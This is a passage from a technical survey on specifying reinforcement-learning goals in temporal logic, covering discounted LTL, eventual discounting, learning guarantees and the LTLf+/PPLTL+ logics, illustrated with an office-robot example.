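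Almagor and colleagues were dissatisfied with formulas such as G(request → F grant), under which a system that answers at once and one that answers after a year are equally correct. A deadline would only separate answers into "on time" and "too late", so they added discounted operators to LTL alongside the ordinary ones. If G is ordinary and F has a discount of 0.9 per step, the score of G(c → F o) depends on the slowest delivery. A robot whose deliveries take three, three and eight steps scores $0.9^8 = 0.43$. If it ever fails to deliver a coffee, even after many successful deliveries, it scores 0.

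A verifier then checks whether every run of a system scores at least some threshold. For F o with a discount of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.3, it only needs to check steps 0 to 11, because $0.9^{12}$ is about 0.28. With exponential discounts like this one, the problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is for LTL. Adding an operator that averages two scores makes some related problems undecidable. *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting* (2014) tested an implementation for known systems, and it performed well with slower discounts except when the formulas included averages.

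### The value of each operator

Alur and colleagues dropped the ordinary operators. A logic that contains all of LTL inherits the proof that no algorithm can learn LTL goals with a guarantee, so every temporal operator in their version has a discount $d$ with $0 \le d < 1$:

$$\varphi ::= p \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi \lor \varphi \mid X_d\,\varphi \mid \varphi\ U_d\ \varphi$$

Almagor and colleagues had criticised an earlier logic for the same restriction, because it cannot express "eventually" without a preference for earlier satisfaction.

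Writing $V_i(\varphi)$ for the value of φ at step $i$, the rules are:

- $V_i(p)$ is 1 if p is true at step $i$ and 0 otherwise
- $V_i(\neg\varphi) = 1 - V_i(\varphi)$
- $V_i(\varphi \lor \psi)$ is the larger of $V_i(\varphi)$ and $V_i(\psi)$
- $V_i(X_d\,\varphi) = d \cdot V_{i+1}(\varphi)$
- $V_i(\varphi\ U_d\ \psi) = \sup_{j \ge i}\ \min\{d^{\,j-i}V_j(\psi),\ \min_{i \le k < j} d^{\,k-i}V_k(\varphi)\}$

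"And" takes the smaller of two values. F and G are shorthand as before. The simplest formulas get these scores at step 0:

| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| $F_d\,o$ | $d^n$ if the robot first reaches the office at step $n$, 0 if it never does |
| $G_d\,\neg h$ | $1 - d^n$ if it first enters a hazard at step $n$, 1 if it never does |
| $\neg h\ U_d\ o$ | $d^n$ if it first reaches the office at step $n$ with no hazard before, otherwise 0 |

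Geometric LTL assigns these same values as probabilities, with $d$ as the chance that a window continues. The two logics differ once formulas combine operators. Here, a conjunction gets the smaller of its two parts' scores, so repeating a requirement doesn't change the score, whereas in geometric LTL $F_m o \land F_m o$ is harder to satisfy than $F_m o$.

Some LTL equivalences still fail. For example, negation no longer commutes with "next". If the robot is away from its charger at step 1, $\neg X_{0.9}\,b$ scores 1 but $X_{0.9}\,\neg b$ scores 0.9.

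### Two discounts in one formula

In the coffee errand $F_{d_1}(c \land F_{d_2}\,o)$, the first discount applies to the time before the robot picks up the coffee, and the second applies to the time it spends carrying the coffee. If both are 0.9, only the delivery time matters. With $d_1 = 0.99$ and $d_2 = 0.9$, a robot that picks up the coffee at step 13 and delivers it at step 16 scores 0.64, while one that picks it up at step 3 and delivers it at step 16 scores 0.25. A designer who wants the coffee delivered hot can therefore set the second discount lower than the first.

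For $F_{d_1} G_{d_2}\,b$, a stay of $m$ steps at the charger that begins at step $n$ scores $d_1^n(1 - d_2^m)$, and the run's score is that of its best stay. Suppose both discounts are 0.9. A robot that spends steps 0 to 9 at its charger and then leaves for good scores 0.65. A robot that arrives at step 10 and stays forever scores 0.35, although only the second run satisfies F G b. Increasing $d_1$ to 0.99 raises the second score to 0.90 and does not change the first.

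Under $G_{d_1} F_{d_2}\,b$, each gap of $m$ steps without a charger visit, beginning at step $n$, has a penalty of $d_1^n(1 - d_2^m)$. The score is 1 minus the largest penalty.

| Charger visits | $d_1 = d_2 = 0.9$ | $d_1 = 0.999$, $d_2 = 0.9$ | LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| every ten steps from step 0, for ever | 0.449 | 0.388 | 1 |
| steps 0 and 10 only | 0.449 | 0.011 | 0 |
| step 0 only | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0 |
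| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Visits beyond the worst gap add nothing to the score, although Alur and colleagues explain the outer discount as a preference for more visits. With both discounts at 0.9, the first gap lowers the score so much that a robot can stop charging after step 10 without lowering it further. The larger outer discount only delays this point, and a robot that stops charging after 500 steps still scores 0.388.

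### A contradiction with a best answer

No run satisfies G b ∧ F ¬b ("always stay at the charger and eventually leave it"). Every policy has a satisfaction probability of zero, so the LTL objective does not distinguish between policies.

The discounted formula $G_d\,b \land F_d\,\neg b$ does rank them. If the robot stays at its charger for $k$ steps and then leaves, the first part scores $1 - d^k$, the second scores $d^k$, and the run's score is the smaller of the two.

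| Steps before leaving | d = 0.9 | d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| 7 | 0.478 | 0.068 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 0.182 |
| 69 | 0.001 | 0.500 |
| never leaves | 0 | 0 |

The two parts balance when $d^k = 1/2$, which gives

$$k = \frac{\log 0.5}{\log d}.$$

This is 6.6 for $d = 0.9$ and 69.0 for $d = 0.99$, so the best whole numbers are 7 and 69. The discount is therefore part of the goal. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer might raise the discount factor to help the agent plan further ahead, but here the same change makes the robot's best stay about ten times as long.

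The same balancing can happen with a task that the robot could complete properly. Suppose the robot should reach the office and avoid hazards, written $F_d\,o \land G_d\,\neg h$ with $d = 0.9$. A dry route takes ten steps and scores $0.9^{10} = 0.35$. A short cut crosses a wet floor, which counts as a hazard. Crossing at step 1 and arriving at step 2 scores only 0.10, because the robot breaks the safety rule so early. Crossing at step 6 and arriving at step 7 scores 0.47. An agent that maximises the score will therefore wait and then cross the wet floor, although the dry route satisfies $G\,\neg h \land F\,o$ with probability 1 and the short cut satisfies it with probability 0.

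Under this formula, a run that enters a hazard on the way to the office scores at most one half. With $d = 0.99$ the dry route scores 0.90, so the robot takes it. The designer could also write $\neg h\ U_d\ o$, which gives the shortcut a score of 0 at every discount.

### Learning with a guarantee

Alur and colleagues prove that an agent can learn discounted LTL with a PAC guarantee, without knowing anything about the transition probabilities. If two traces agree up to step $T$, their scores differ by at most $d_{\max}^T$, where $d_{\max}$ is the largest discount in the formula. The agent can therefore choose

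$$T \ge \frac{\log \varepsilon}{\log d_{\max}}$$

and ignore everything after step $T$, at a cost of at most $\varepsilon$. The learner then treats the task as a finite one of $T$ steps. It stores the whole sequence of labels so far, computes the formula's score at the end, and uses that score as the only reward. Existing algorithms can learn such finite tasks with a guarantee.

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a largest discount of 0.9, $T$ is 44 however many operators the formula has. The corresponding proof for randomly expiring operators needed 4,603 steps for three operators. The construction is still far from practical, because four propositions give 16 possible labels and up to $16^{44}$, or about $10^{53}$, label sequences of length 44. As in Yang and colleagues' proof for geometric LTL, the amount of experience need not be polynomial.

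The guarantee applies to the expected score, which can still be higher for a risky policy than for a safe one. For $F_{0.9}\,o$, the scores are the same as under geometric LTL, so the risky corridor still scores higher than the slow lift.

### How much the robot has to remember

For plain LTL in a finite environment, some optimal policy always needs only finite memory. Alur and colleagues show that discounted LTL can require unlimited memory when its discounts differ. In an office version of their example, the robot waits for a lift that arrives at a random time and takes it to its charger. It then decides how long to stay before going to the office for good. The formula is

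$$F_{d_1} G_{d_2}\,b \land F_{d_2}\,o \qquad \text{with } d_1 < d_2.$$

If the wait lasts $w$ steps and the stay $k$ steps, the run scores the smaller of $d_1^w(1 - d_2^k)$ and $d_2^{w+k}$. A long wait shrinks the first quantity faster than the second, so the robot has to stay longer at the charger to bring them back into balance. With $d_1 = 0.8$ and $d_2 = 0.9$, the best choices are:

| Steps spent waiting | Best stay at the charger |
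|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 10 | 13 |
| 20 | 23 |
| 50 | 55 |

Since the wait can last any number of steps, a policy with a finite counter cannot act optimally after every possible wait. But limiting the counter lowers the score only slightly, because after a wait of 50 steps even the best stay scores only about 0.000014. Alur and colleagues confirm that for any $\varepsilon$ above zero, some policy with finite memory comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best score. In 2023, it was an open problem whether an algorithm can exactly compute optimal policies when the discounts differ, even if the transition probabilities are known.

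If all the operators share one discount, finite memory is enough. Alur and colleagues prove this by turning the formula into a reward machine whose total discounted reward equals the formula's score on every trace. They build it from the smallest parts upwards:

- For a proposition, the machine gives a reward of $1-d$ at every step if the proposition is true at step 0, and nothing otherwise. The discounted total is 1 or 0.
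- For "not", it replaces each reward $r$ with $(1-d) - r$.
- For "next", it waits one step and then starts the machine for the inner formula.
- For "or", it runs both machines and keeps its own total equal to the larger of theirs.

The last rule needs only finite memory, even though the difference between two totals could take infinitely many values. After $n$ steps, neither machine can add more than $d^n$ to its total. Once one is ahead by that much, the other can never overtake it, so the combined machine drops the one behind. The proof expands $F_d\,\varphi$ into φ ∨ $X_d\,\varphi$ ∨ $X_d X_d\,\varphi$ ∨ … and drops each term that can no longer have the highest total.

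In the charger contradiction with $d = 0.9$, the machine gives no reward while the robot is at the charger. It counts the robot's steps there, and needs to count only to seven. When the robot leaves, it starts receiving 0.1 per step. If it stayed for fewer than seven steps, these rewards stop when their discounted total reaches $1 - 0.9^k$. Otherwise they continue forever, and the total is $0.9^k$.

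An agent can pair this machine with its environment and use any standard algorithm with $d$ as the discount factor. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that some LTL formulas cannot be translated this way, because no discounted reward machine gives the right optimal policies for them under all transition probabilities.

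### Discounting only as a device

A designer who wants the highest satisfaction probability can still use discounting, provided that it disappears from the goal in the end. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, reward every visit to an accepting state of the automaton and discount only at those visits, as some earlier methods for endless goals did. A run with $N$ visits has a return of

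$$1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{N-1} = \frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma},$$

however much time passes between them.

Their motivating example resembles Hahn and colleagues' choice between two charging routes. The safe action leads to an accepting state on every second step for ever. With probability α, the risky action leads to one on every step, and otherwise it leads to a dead end. With ordinary discounting, the expected returns are $1/(1-\gamma^2)$ and $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$, so the agent takes the risk whenever α exceeds $1/(1+\gamma)$. For γ near 1, the agent takes the risk for almost any α above one half. Voloshin and colleagues say that this holds for every discount factor, but with α = 0.6, the agent chooses the safe action for any γ below two thirds. With eventual discounting, the safe action is better for every α below 1 if γ is close enough to 1.

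They also bound the error. The learned policy's satisfaction probability falls short of the best possible by at most

$$2 \log(1/\gamma) \cdot \sup_\pi O_\pi,$$

where $O_\pi$ is the average number of accepting visits on the runs that fail under policy π. If $O_\pi$ is at most 5 for every policy, γ = 0.99 limits the loss to 0.10 and γ = 0.999 limits it to 0.01. If some policy's failing runs make 1,000 visits on average before they fail, even γ = 0.999 guarantees nothing. The designer doesn't know this number in advance, and with infinitely many policies it may have no upper limit. The bound therefore doesn't escape the impossibility result for LTL, as Voloshin and colleagues acknowledge.

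Their experiments used two grid worlds, a continuous plane with coloured zones, and a driving simulator. They also tested counterfactual experience replay, which Olivieri and colleagues later used for finite-trace formulas. It sped up learning in every environment except the driving simulator. The runs with and without replay both used eventual discounting, so the results are no evidence that eventual discounting beats ordinary discounting. The learned policies looked right, but the researchers did not measure satisfaction probabilities.

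Leaving steps undiscounted also brings back stranded cells, where updates never correct a wrong value estimate. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, show that such an estimate can make a dead end look better than an accepting state. They prove that the Bellman equation has only the correct solution if the value is 0 in every set of states that the agent can never leave and that contains no accepting state. A learner doesn't know at first which sets these are. A table of estimates that starts at zero will stay at zero there, but a neural network's estimates may not. *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024) examines when repeated updates converge.

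Another way to remove the discount is to raise the discount factor toward 1 in rounds. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* runs a learner for discounted rewards in each round. In round $k$, the discount factor is $1 - 1/k$, the permitted error is $1/k$ and the permitted probability of failure is $1/k^2$. These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail.

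### When speed is worth some risk

*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) discounts every step. Under eventual discounting, a robot that reaches the office in ten steps and one that takes a million get the same return for F o. Jackermeier and Abate think a designer will often accept a slightly lower satisfaction probability for a faster robot. They use the two-action example with α = 0.99, where the risky action doubles the frequency of visits and lowers the satisfaction probability by one percentage point.

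That trade seems reasonable, but under the same rule the agent would also accept much worse ones. At γ = 0.99, it would still take the risk with α = 0.51.

Adding up discounted visits also differs from discounted LTL. The two objectives agree up to a constant factor for F o, but Jackermeier and Abate leave the general relationship open. In the two-action example, if accepting visits are charger visits and the goal is $G_d F_d\,b$, the safe action is better for every α below 1. The worst gap is the single step before the first visit, which both actions share, so more frequent visits later do not increase the value. If the robot started at its charger, a later gap would be the worst, and with $d = 0.9$ the risky action would be better for α above 0.91.

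DeepLTL outperformed earlier methods in both satisfaction probability and speed, but its experiments did not compare the two ways of discounting. Other researchers have continued to use discounting as a technical tool. *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic* (2024) builds on eventual discounting. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proves optimality in finite environments using the gap in satisfaction probability between the best policy and the next best. Discounted LTL itself has been used less in practice. Alur and colleagues report no experiments, and in 2025 *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* listed it as future work.

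*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) gives a learning guarantee for LTL without discounting. The three researchers, who also worked on the learning results for discounted LTL, note that discounted logics have "significantly different semantics". Their algorithm needs an amount of experience that is polynomial in the usual quantities and the recurrence time, which is the number of steps after which, with high probability, a run has visited every state of some inescapable set twice. The algorithm treats any action it has not tried often enough as a sure success, which draws the agent towards it, and stops when the current policy can no longer reach such an action within the recurrence time.

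The user has to supply the recurrence time or an upper bound on it. A bound can be calculated from the smallest nonzero transition probability, but it may be far longer than the true recurrence time. For ten states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and a permitted error of 0.1, the bound is about 600 billion steps.

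## 2024 to 2026: infinite goals built from finite-trace formulas

Discounted logics make infinite goals easier to learn by changing what the goals mean, while another line of work keeps the meaning of LTL and changes how designers write the goals. LTLf formulas translate into finite automata, which textbook methods can convert into minimal DFAs, but on a finite trace G F b only requires b to hold at the last step. LTL keeps the intended meaning, that b holds infinitely often, but its formulas need Büchi automata, which are much harder to make deterministic. In *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024) proposed two logics that describe infinite traces but rely mostly on DFAs.

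### Four quantifiers over prefixes

An LTLf+ formula puts one of four quantifiers in front of an LTLf formula Φ:

- ∀Φ: every prefix of the infinite trace satisfies Φ.
- ∃Φ: at least one prefix does.
- ∀∃Φ: infinitely many prefixes do.
- ∃∀Φ: all but finitely many prefixes do.

These are Manna and Pnueli's four classes: safety, guarantee, recurrence and persistence. Designers can join such formulas with "and", "or" and "not", but cannot put a quantifier inside a temporal operator. PPLTL+ works the same way, with past formulas in place of LTLf formulas.

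| Goal | LTL | LTLf+ | PPLTL+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| never enter a hazard | G ¬h | ∀(G ¬h) | ∀(¬h) |
| visit the office at some point | F o | ∃(F o) | ∃(o) |
| return to the charger again and again | G F b | ∀∃(F(last ∧ b)) | ∀∃(b) |
| settle at the charger for good | F G b | ∃∀(F(last ∧ b)) | ∃∀(b) |
| every coffee leads to an office visit | G(c → F o) | ∀∃(G(c → F o)) | ∀∃((¬c S o) ∨ H ¬c) |
| complete a coffee delivery again and again | G F(c ∧ X F o) | ∀∃(F(c ∧ X(¬o U (o ∧ last)))) | ∀∃(o ∧ Y(¬o S c)) |

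The PPLTL+ versions are often shorter because a past formula is evaluated from the last label of the prefix. The same formula can mean different things in the two logics. For example, ∀(¬h) forbids hazards forever in PPLTL+, but in LTLf+ it only forbids a hazard at step 0, because every prefix has the same first label.

The position of a quantifier also affects a formula's meaning. The formula ∃(F o ∧ G ¬h) requires only one prefix in which the robot reaches the office and meets no hazard, so the robot may drive into a hazard afterwards. To forbid hazards forever, the designer has to write ∃(F o) ∧ ∀(G ¬h).

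PPLTL+ is close to Manna and Pnueli's 1990 notation, which used G and F where PPLTL+ uses ∀ and ∃. Aminof and colleagues also point out that the base logic need not be LTLf or PPLTL. With LDLf, a designer could put ∀∃ in front of the earlier formula ⟨(D; D)*; w*⟩end to require that the two colleagues have had equally many coffees at infinitely many points, which LTL cannot express.

### One delivery or many

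In one run, the robot repeats a four-step loop forever, with the labels {c}, {}, {o} and {b}. In a second run, it makes one delivery and then stays at its charger forever. The table shows which prefixes satisfy the delivery formula from the last row above and which satisfy the plain coffee errand, F(c ∧ X F o).

| Last step of the prefix | Loop: label | Delivery | Errand | One delivery: label | Delivery | Errand |
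|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {c} | false | false | {c} | false | false |
| 1 | {} | false | false | {} | false | false |
| 2 | {o} | true | true | {o} | true | true |
| 3 | {b} | false | true | {b} | false | true |
| 4 | {c} | false | true | {b} | false | true |
| 5 | {} | false | true | {b} | false | true |
| 6 | {o} | true | true | {b} | false | true |
| 7 | {b} | false | true | {b} | false | true |

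On the loop, the delivery formula is true at steps 2, 6, 10 and so on. The loop therefore satisfies it under ∃ and ∀∃, but not under ∀ or ∃∀. The second run satisfies it only under ∃.

Applying ∀∃ to the formula "a delivery has occurred" does not require repeated deliveries. Once one prefix contains a delivery, every longer prefix does too, so a single delivery satisfies the objective.

The formula ∀∃(F(c ∧ F(o ∧ last))) ties only the office visit to the end of the prefix, so a robot can still satisfy it by fetching coffee once and then returning to the office empty-handed infinitely often. Each return ends a new prefix that contains the same coffee. *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (Hausmann, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula of this shape for a robot that should visit A and then B infinitely often, but the formula requires only one visit to A. The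 delivery formula avoids this mistake by allowing no office visit between the coffee and the end of the prefix.

### The same power as LTL

Aminof and colleagues proved that LTLf+, PPLTL+ and LTL can express the same properties of infinite traces. Their proof is short because it combines two known results: LTLf and PPLTL can express the same properties of finite traces, and Manna and Pnueli's combinations of past formulas can express every LTL property. The proof shows that every LTL formula has an equivalent LTLf+ formula, but it doesn't show how to find one.

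Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques*, gave the first direct translation. It starts by splitting the LTL formula into cases, with a method that Javier Esparza, Rubén Rubio and Salomon Sickert published in 2024. Each case fixes what happens infinitely often and what eventually holds for good. For G(c → F o), the cases simplify to

$$G F o \lor \big((c \to F o)\ U\ G \neg c\big).$$

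Either the robot visits the office infinitely often, or it eventually stops fetching coffee and delivers every coffee it fetched before then. The first case becomes ∀∃(F(last ∧ o)), and the second becomes ∃∀(G(c → F o)), with the inner formulas read on finite traces. The result is correct but longer than the hand-written ∀∃(G(c → F o)).

For parts of the form G F φ, where φ is co-safe, the translation has to avoid both mistakes from the delivery example. Weinhuber and colleagues accept a prefix only if the part of it from some starting step onward satisfies φ but would not satisfy φ without its last label. Each starting step then contributes at most one accepted prefix, so infinitely many accepted prefixes require infinitely many starting steps. When φ is c ∧ X F o, this gives a formula equivalent to the delivery formula.

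Splitting a formula into cases can make it exponentially longer, and the rest of the translation takes linear time. Translating LTL to a deterministic automaton through LTLf+ is still doubly exponential in the worst case, the same as translating it directly.

### Two different bills

| Problem | LTL | LTLf+ | PPLTL+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does some infinite trace satisfy the formula? | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
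| Can an agent satisfy it against any environment? | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

EXPSPACE means memory exponential in the formula's length, and EXPTIME and 2EXPTIME mean singly and doubly exponential time. In the first row, LTLf+ is harder than either LTL or LTLf because checking a formula such as ∀Φ requires the algorithm to follow the DFA for Φ along the trace and remember its current state. Ignoring constants, recording the current state takes 1,024 bits for a DFA with $2^{2^{10}}$ states, but only 10 bits for a past formula's DFA with $2^{10}$ states.

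PPLTL+ looks better than LTL in the second row, but it does not make every LTL goal easier to solve. The LTL problem provably needs doubly exponential time in the worst case, so some LTL goals must become exponentially longer in PPLTL+. Aminof and colleagues note that other goals are exponentially shorter in PPLTL+ than in LTL. As with past formulas on finite traces, PPLTL+ benefits designers whose goals are short in that form from the start.

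### From a formula to a policy

In *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives*, De Giacomo, Li and colleagues (2025) use these logics to find a policy with the highest satisfaction probability when the transition probabilities are known. They build a DFA for each finite-trace part and turn it into a Büchi automaton in a way that depends on the quantifier:

- For ∃Φ, they make every accepting state permanent, so that one good prefix is enough.
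- For ∀Φ, they build the DFA for ¬Φ, make its accepting states permanent, and then accept in all the other states instead.
- For ∀∃Φ, they leave the DFA as it is. It visits accepting states infinitely often exactly when infinitely many prefixes satisfy Φ.
- For ∃∀Φ, they make two copies of the DFA. The automaton starts in the first copy and may jump to the second at any step. The second copy keeps only the accepting states, and the automaton rejects if the DFA would leave them.

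Reading a DFA as a Büchi automaton is therefore correct for ∀∃. The 2006 shortcut was wrong because it read a Büchi automaton as a finite automaton.

The construction joins two parts with "or" by running both automata side by side and accepting whenever either does. For "and", it adds one bit that records which automaton must reach an accepting state next, and the bit switches each time that automaton does.

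The patrol goal from the section on endless goals becomes ∀∃(b) ∧ ∀∃(o) ∧ ∀(¬h) in PPLTL+. Each part needs two states, and each join multiplies the two state counts and doubles the result. Joining the first two parts therefore gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states, and adding the third gives 2 × 8 × 2 = 32. On the grid of 108 cells, this produces up to 3,456 cell-state pairs. A hand-made automaton for the same goal can have four states, which gives up to 432 pairs.

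Minimising the DFAs before joining them limits this growth but cannot eliminate it. De Giacomo and colleagues note that the automata for ∃ and ∀ are easy to minimise, but minimising those for ∀∃ and ∃∀ can be NP-complete. They therefore suggest fast methods that remove only some of the surplus states. In the worst case, the size of the final automaton is doubly exponential in the length of an LTLf+ formula and singly exponential in the length of a PPLTL+ formula.

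### When an automaton may guess

The jump in the construction for ∃∀ is a guess about the future, which the agent makes as an extra action, as in Hahn and colleagues' method. A nondeterministic automaton is "good for MDPs" if, in every finite MDP, the agent's best chance of producing an accepting run by making such guesses equals its best chance of satisfying the goal.

Not every correct automaton has this property. Suppose a lift takes the robot to its charger or to the office, each with probability one half, and the robot stays there forever. The goal ∃∀(b) ∨ ∃∀(o) is then certain to hold. An automaton that chooses at the start which half of the goal to check accepts the right traces, because every trace that satisfies the goal has a correct choice. But the agent must make that choice before the lift moves, so it succeeds only half the time. The construction for "or" therefore runs both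 automata side by side, although that takes 4 × 4 = 16 states here and an early choice would take only 4 + 4 + 1 = 9.

The jump for ∃∀ is harmless because the agent can delay it until the robot has entered a set of states that it will keep visiting forever. Under a finite-memory policy, this happens with probability 1. If the robot is at the charger in every state of the set, the agent can then jump safely. Otherwise, the robot will keep leaving the charger, and the goal fails whatever the agent guesses.

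Delaying the guess would not help against an opponent who can see it. For example, a colleague who can push the robot off its charger could wait for the guess, push the robot away once, and never touch it again. If the robot never guesses, the colleague leaves it alone. In both cases the robot can settle at its charger and meet the goal, but the automaton never accepts. Random disturbances cannot depend on the guess in this way. For problems with an opponent, Aminof and colleagues therefore keep the automaton deterministic and give it a more complicated acceptance condition.

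If a formula has 42 parts with ∃∀, the agent could also have to guess among $2^{42}$ combinations of jumps at one step. De Giacomo and colleagues suggest letting the parts take turns, which leaves at most two choices per step but makes the automaton 42 times as large.

### Proofs, solvers and the missing experiment

De Giacomo and colleagues prove that their automata are correct and good for MDPs, and that the resulting policy is optimal. They report no experiments and leave an implementation in the model checker PRISM to future work.

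The first working solvers are for problems with an opponent. Hausmann and colleagues built two of them into LydiaSyft+. The first solver treats every part of the formula as a recurrence or persistence condition. The second handles ∃ and ∀ separately by splitting the problem into smaller ones. In tests on a laptop with a one-hour limit per problem, the second solver was faster and solved more problems about a binary counter. It also did better on formulas that combined ∀∃ with ∃, while the first did better when every part had ∃.

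They also compared a finite goal, "visit A, then B", with its repeated version. Both took a few milliseconds, so they concluded that the new logic adds no overhead. One tiny example is weak evidence for that, especially since the repeated formula is the one that requires only a single visit to A.

*Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (De Giacomo, Hagemeier and colleagues, 2026) tests four algorithms for formulas that use only ∃ and ∀. Three performed about as well as existing tools. This supports the claim that such formulas are about as practical as LTLf, but these formulas leave out recurrence, the main reason to want the new logics. Weinhuber and colleagues implemented their translation from LTL using the Spot library but report no measurements.

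The closest measurements for MDPs are of automata built from LTL. In *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning*, Weinhuber, De Giacomo and colleagues (2025) shrink automata that are good for MDPs, partly by replacing some of the agent's guesses with coin tosses. Their method considerably reduced the number of states on goals from more than eight sources in planning, verification and reinforcement learning. They also give a direct construction for G F φ with co-safe φ that is at most singly exponential, a better worst-case bound than going through LTLf+, where the DFA can be doubly exponential.

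No published experiment seems to have trained a learning agent on LTLf+ or PPLTL+ goals, though nothing in the theory prevents it. The earlier rewards for visits to accepting states should work with these logics' automata, since they are Büchi automata that are good for MDPs. But the new logics would not make infinite goals easier to learn with a guarantee. They express the same properties as LTL, so Yang and colleagues' impossibility result applies to ∃(F o) as it does to F o.

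The most closely related learning paper is *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, which shares three authors with the 2026 translation. Its agents receive tasks in ordinary LTL. The method builds the automaton as the agent needs it and gives the policy information from each state about what the task still requires. It outperformed earlier methods and handled complex formulas on which they failed, so better automata can help a learner, but the experiments did not test whether LTLf+ would produce such automata.

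## 2017 to 2026: which formulas reinforcement learning experiments use

Papers on learning from LTL usually define the whole logic and then test a small part of it. The table below covers the test formulas of seven papers. Two are from 2017. In one, Littman and colleagues introduced geometric LTL. In the other, *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, Li, Vasile and Belta trained robot arms with a logic they called truncated LTL. The most recent, *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026), describes agents that follow formulas not used in training.

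The seven papers are a convenience sample, not the result of a systematic search. Each one prints its test formulas or describes them clearly in words. Length is the number of temporal operators in the longest formula each paper gives.

| Paper | Logic | Temporal operators | Length | Needs an infinite trace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Littman and colleagues, 2017 | geometric LTL | F, U | 3 | no |
| Li and colleagues, 2017 | truncated LTL | F, G, U, X, "then" | 14 | no |
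| Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2018 | co-safe LTL | F, U | 5 | no |
| De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018 (Sapientino) | LTLf | G, U, X | at least 9 | no |
| Shah and colleagues, 2024 | LTL | F, G | 5 | all 3 tasks |
| Jackermeier and Abate, 2024 | LTL | F, G, U | 12 | 10 of 26 listed formulas |
| Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026 | LTL | F, G, U | 12 | 18 of 36 main formulas |

A sample of seven papers can show that a kind of formula is in use, but not how common it is. The papers are also not independent, since Jackermeier and Abate worked on both of the last two, and FlatWorld, a plane with overlapping coloured regions, appears in two of the seven. Olivieri and colleagues write that most work on logical rewards uses LTLf, but only one paper in the table names it, so the sample probably under-represents that work.

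### Eight recurring shapes

Most of the test formulas combine a few simple shapes. Littman and colleagues matched five of them to classic reinforcement learning benchmarks.

| Shape | Formula | The robot must | Classic benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| reach | F o | visit the office at some point | mountain car: get to the top of the hill |
| avoid | G ¬h | never enter a hazard | cart-pole: never drop the pole |
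| reach while avoiding | ¬h U o | reach the office with no hazard on the way | 4×3 grid: reach one corner, avoid the cell below it |
| ordered sequence | F(c ∧ F o) | pick up coffee, then visit the office | taxi: collect a passenger, then deliver them |
| stabilise | F G b | settle at the charger for good | pendulum: swing it up and keep it there |
| choice | F(o ∨ b) | visit the office or the charger | none given |
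| patrol | G F o ∧ G F b | keep returning to both places | none given |
| respond | G(c → F o) | follow every coffee with an office visit | none given |

The formulas match the tasks less closely than they appear to in the table. In the usual version of mountain car, the agent loses a point for every step, so it learns to climb quickly, but a climb of any length satisfies F p. Geometric LTL restores the preference for speed because its time windows expire. If a pendulum episode has a fixed length, F G p interpreted over the finite trace requires the pendulum to be upright only at the last step.

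It is easy to write the wrong formula for visiting regions in order. Shah and colleagues give F y ∧ X F r for reaching the yellow region and then the red one, but a robot that visits red at step 5 and yellow at step 9 also satisfies it. The second F has to go inside the first, as in F(y ∧ F r). This still allows the robot to pass through red before yellow as well as after, and adding ¬r U y forbids the earlier visit. The mistake did not affect the experiments, which tested only patrols.

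An agent's choice between options matters when some are riskier than others. In one of Jackermeier and Abate's tests, the agent had to reach a green or a yellow zone without touching blue first, and also visit magenta. Blue zones made green riskier to reach. Their method, DeepLTL, succeeded in 79.6% of runs. GCRL-LTL, an earlier method that does not account for safety when choosing a route through the automaton, headed for green and succeeded in 9.2%.

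Some formulas hide a choice that has only one workable answer. One of DeepLTL's tests is

$$G((\text{green} \lor \text{yellow}) \to F\,\text{blue}) \land F G(\text{green} \lor \text{magenta}).$$

The agent has to settle in magenta, although the second part on its own would also let it settle in green. Every step in green requires a later visit to blue, and the zones don't overlap, so an agent that settles in green breaks the first part.

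### The same shapes in software

In 1999, Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett published a catalogue of patterns for specifying software, which later inspired Declare. The catalogue combines patterns such as existence, absence, precedence and response with scopes like the whole run or the part before some event. Reach is the existence pattern, and avoid is the absence pattern. Reach while avoiding, ¬h U o, requires that o occurs and that h is absent before it.

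The shapes F(c ∧ F o) and F G b fit the catalogue less well. The catalogue's chains of events either respond to a trigger or must precede something, whereas F(c ∧ F o) is a goal in itself. The catalogue has no pattern for F G b.

Response was the most common pattern among the 555 software specifications they collected. It has a smaller role in the learning experiments, and a different one. A program has to answer requests that someone else makes. In most of the learning tests, the agent controls the trigger, as the office robot does with its coffee. One of Jackermeier and colleagues' warehouse tasks is

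$$F G\,\text{crate} \land G(\text{vase} \to F(\text{door} \land \neg\text{crate})).$$

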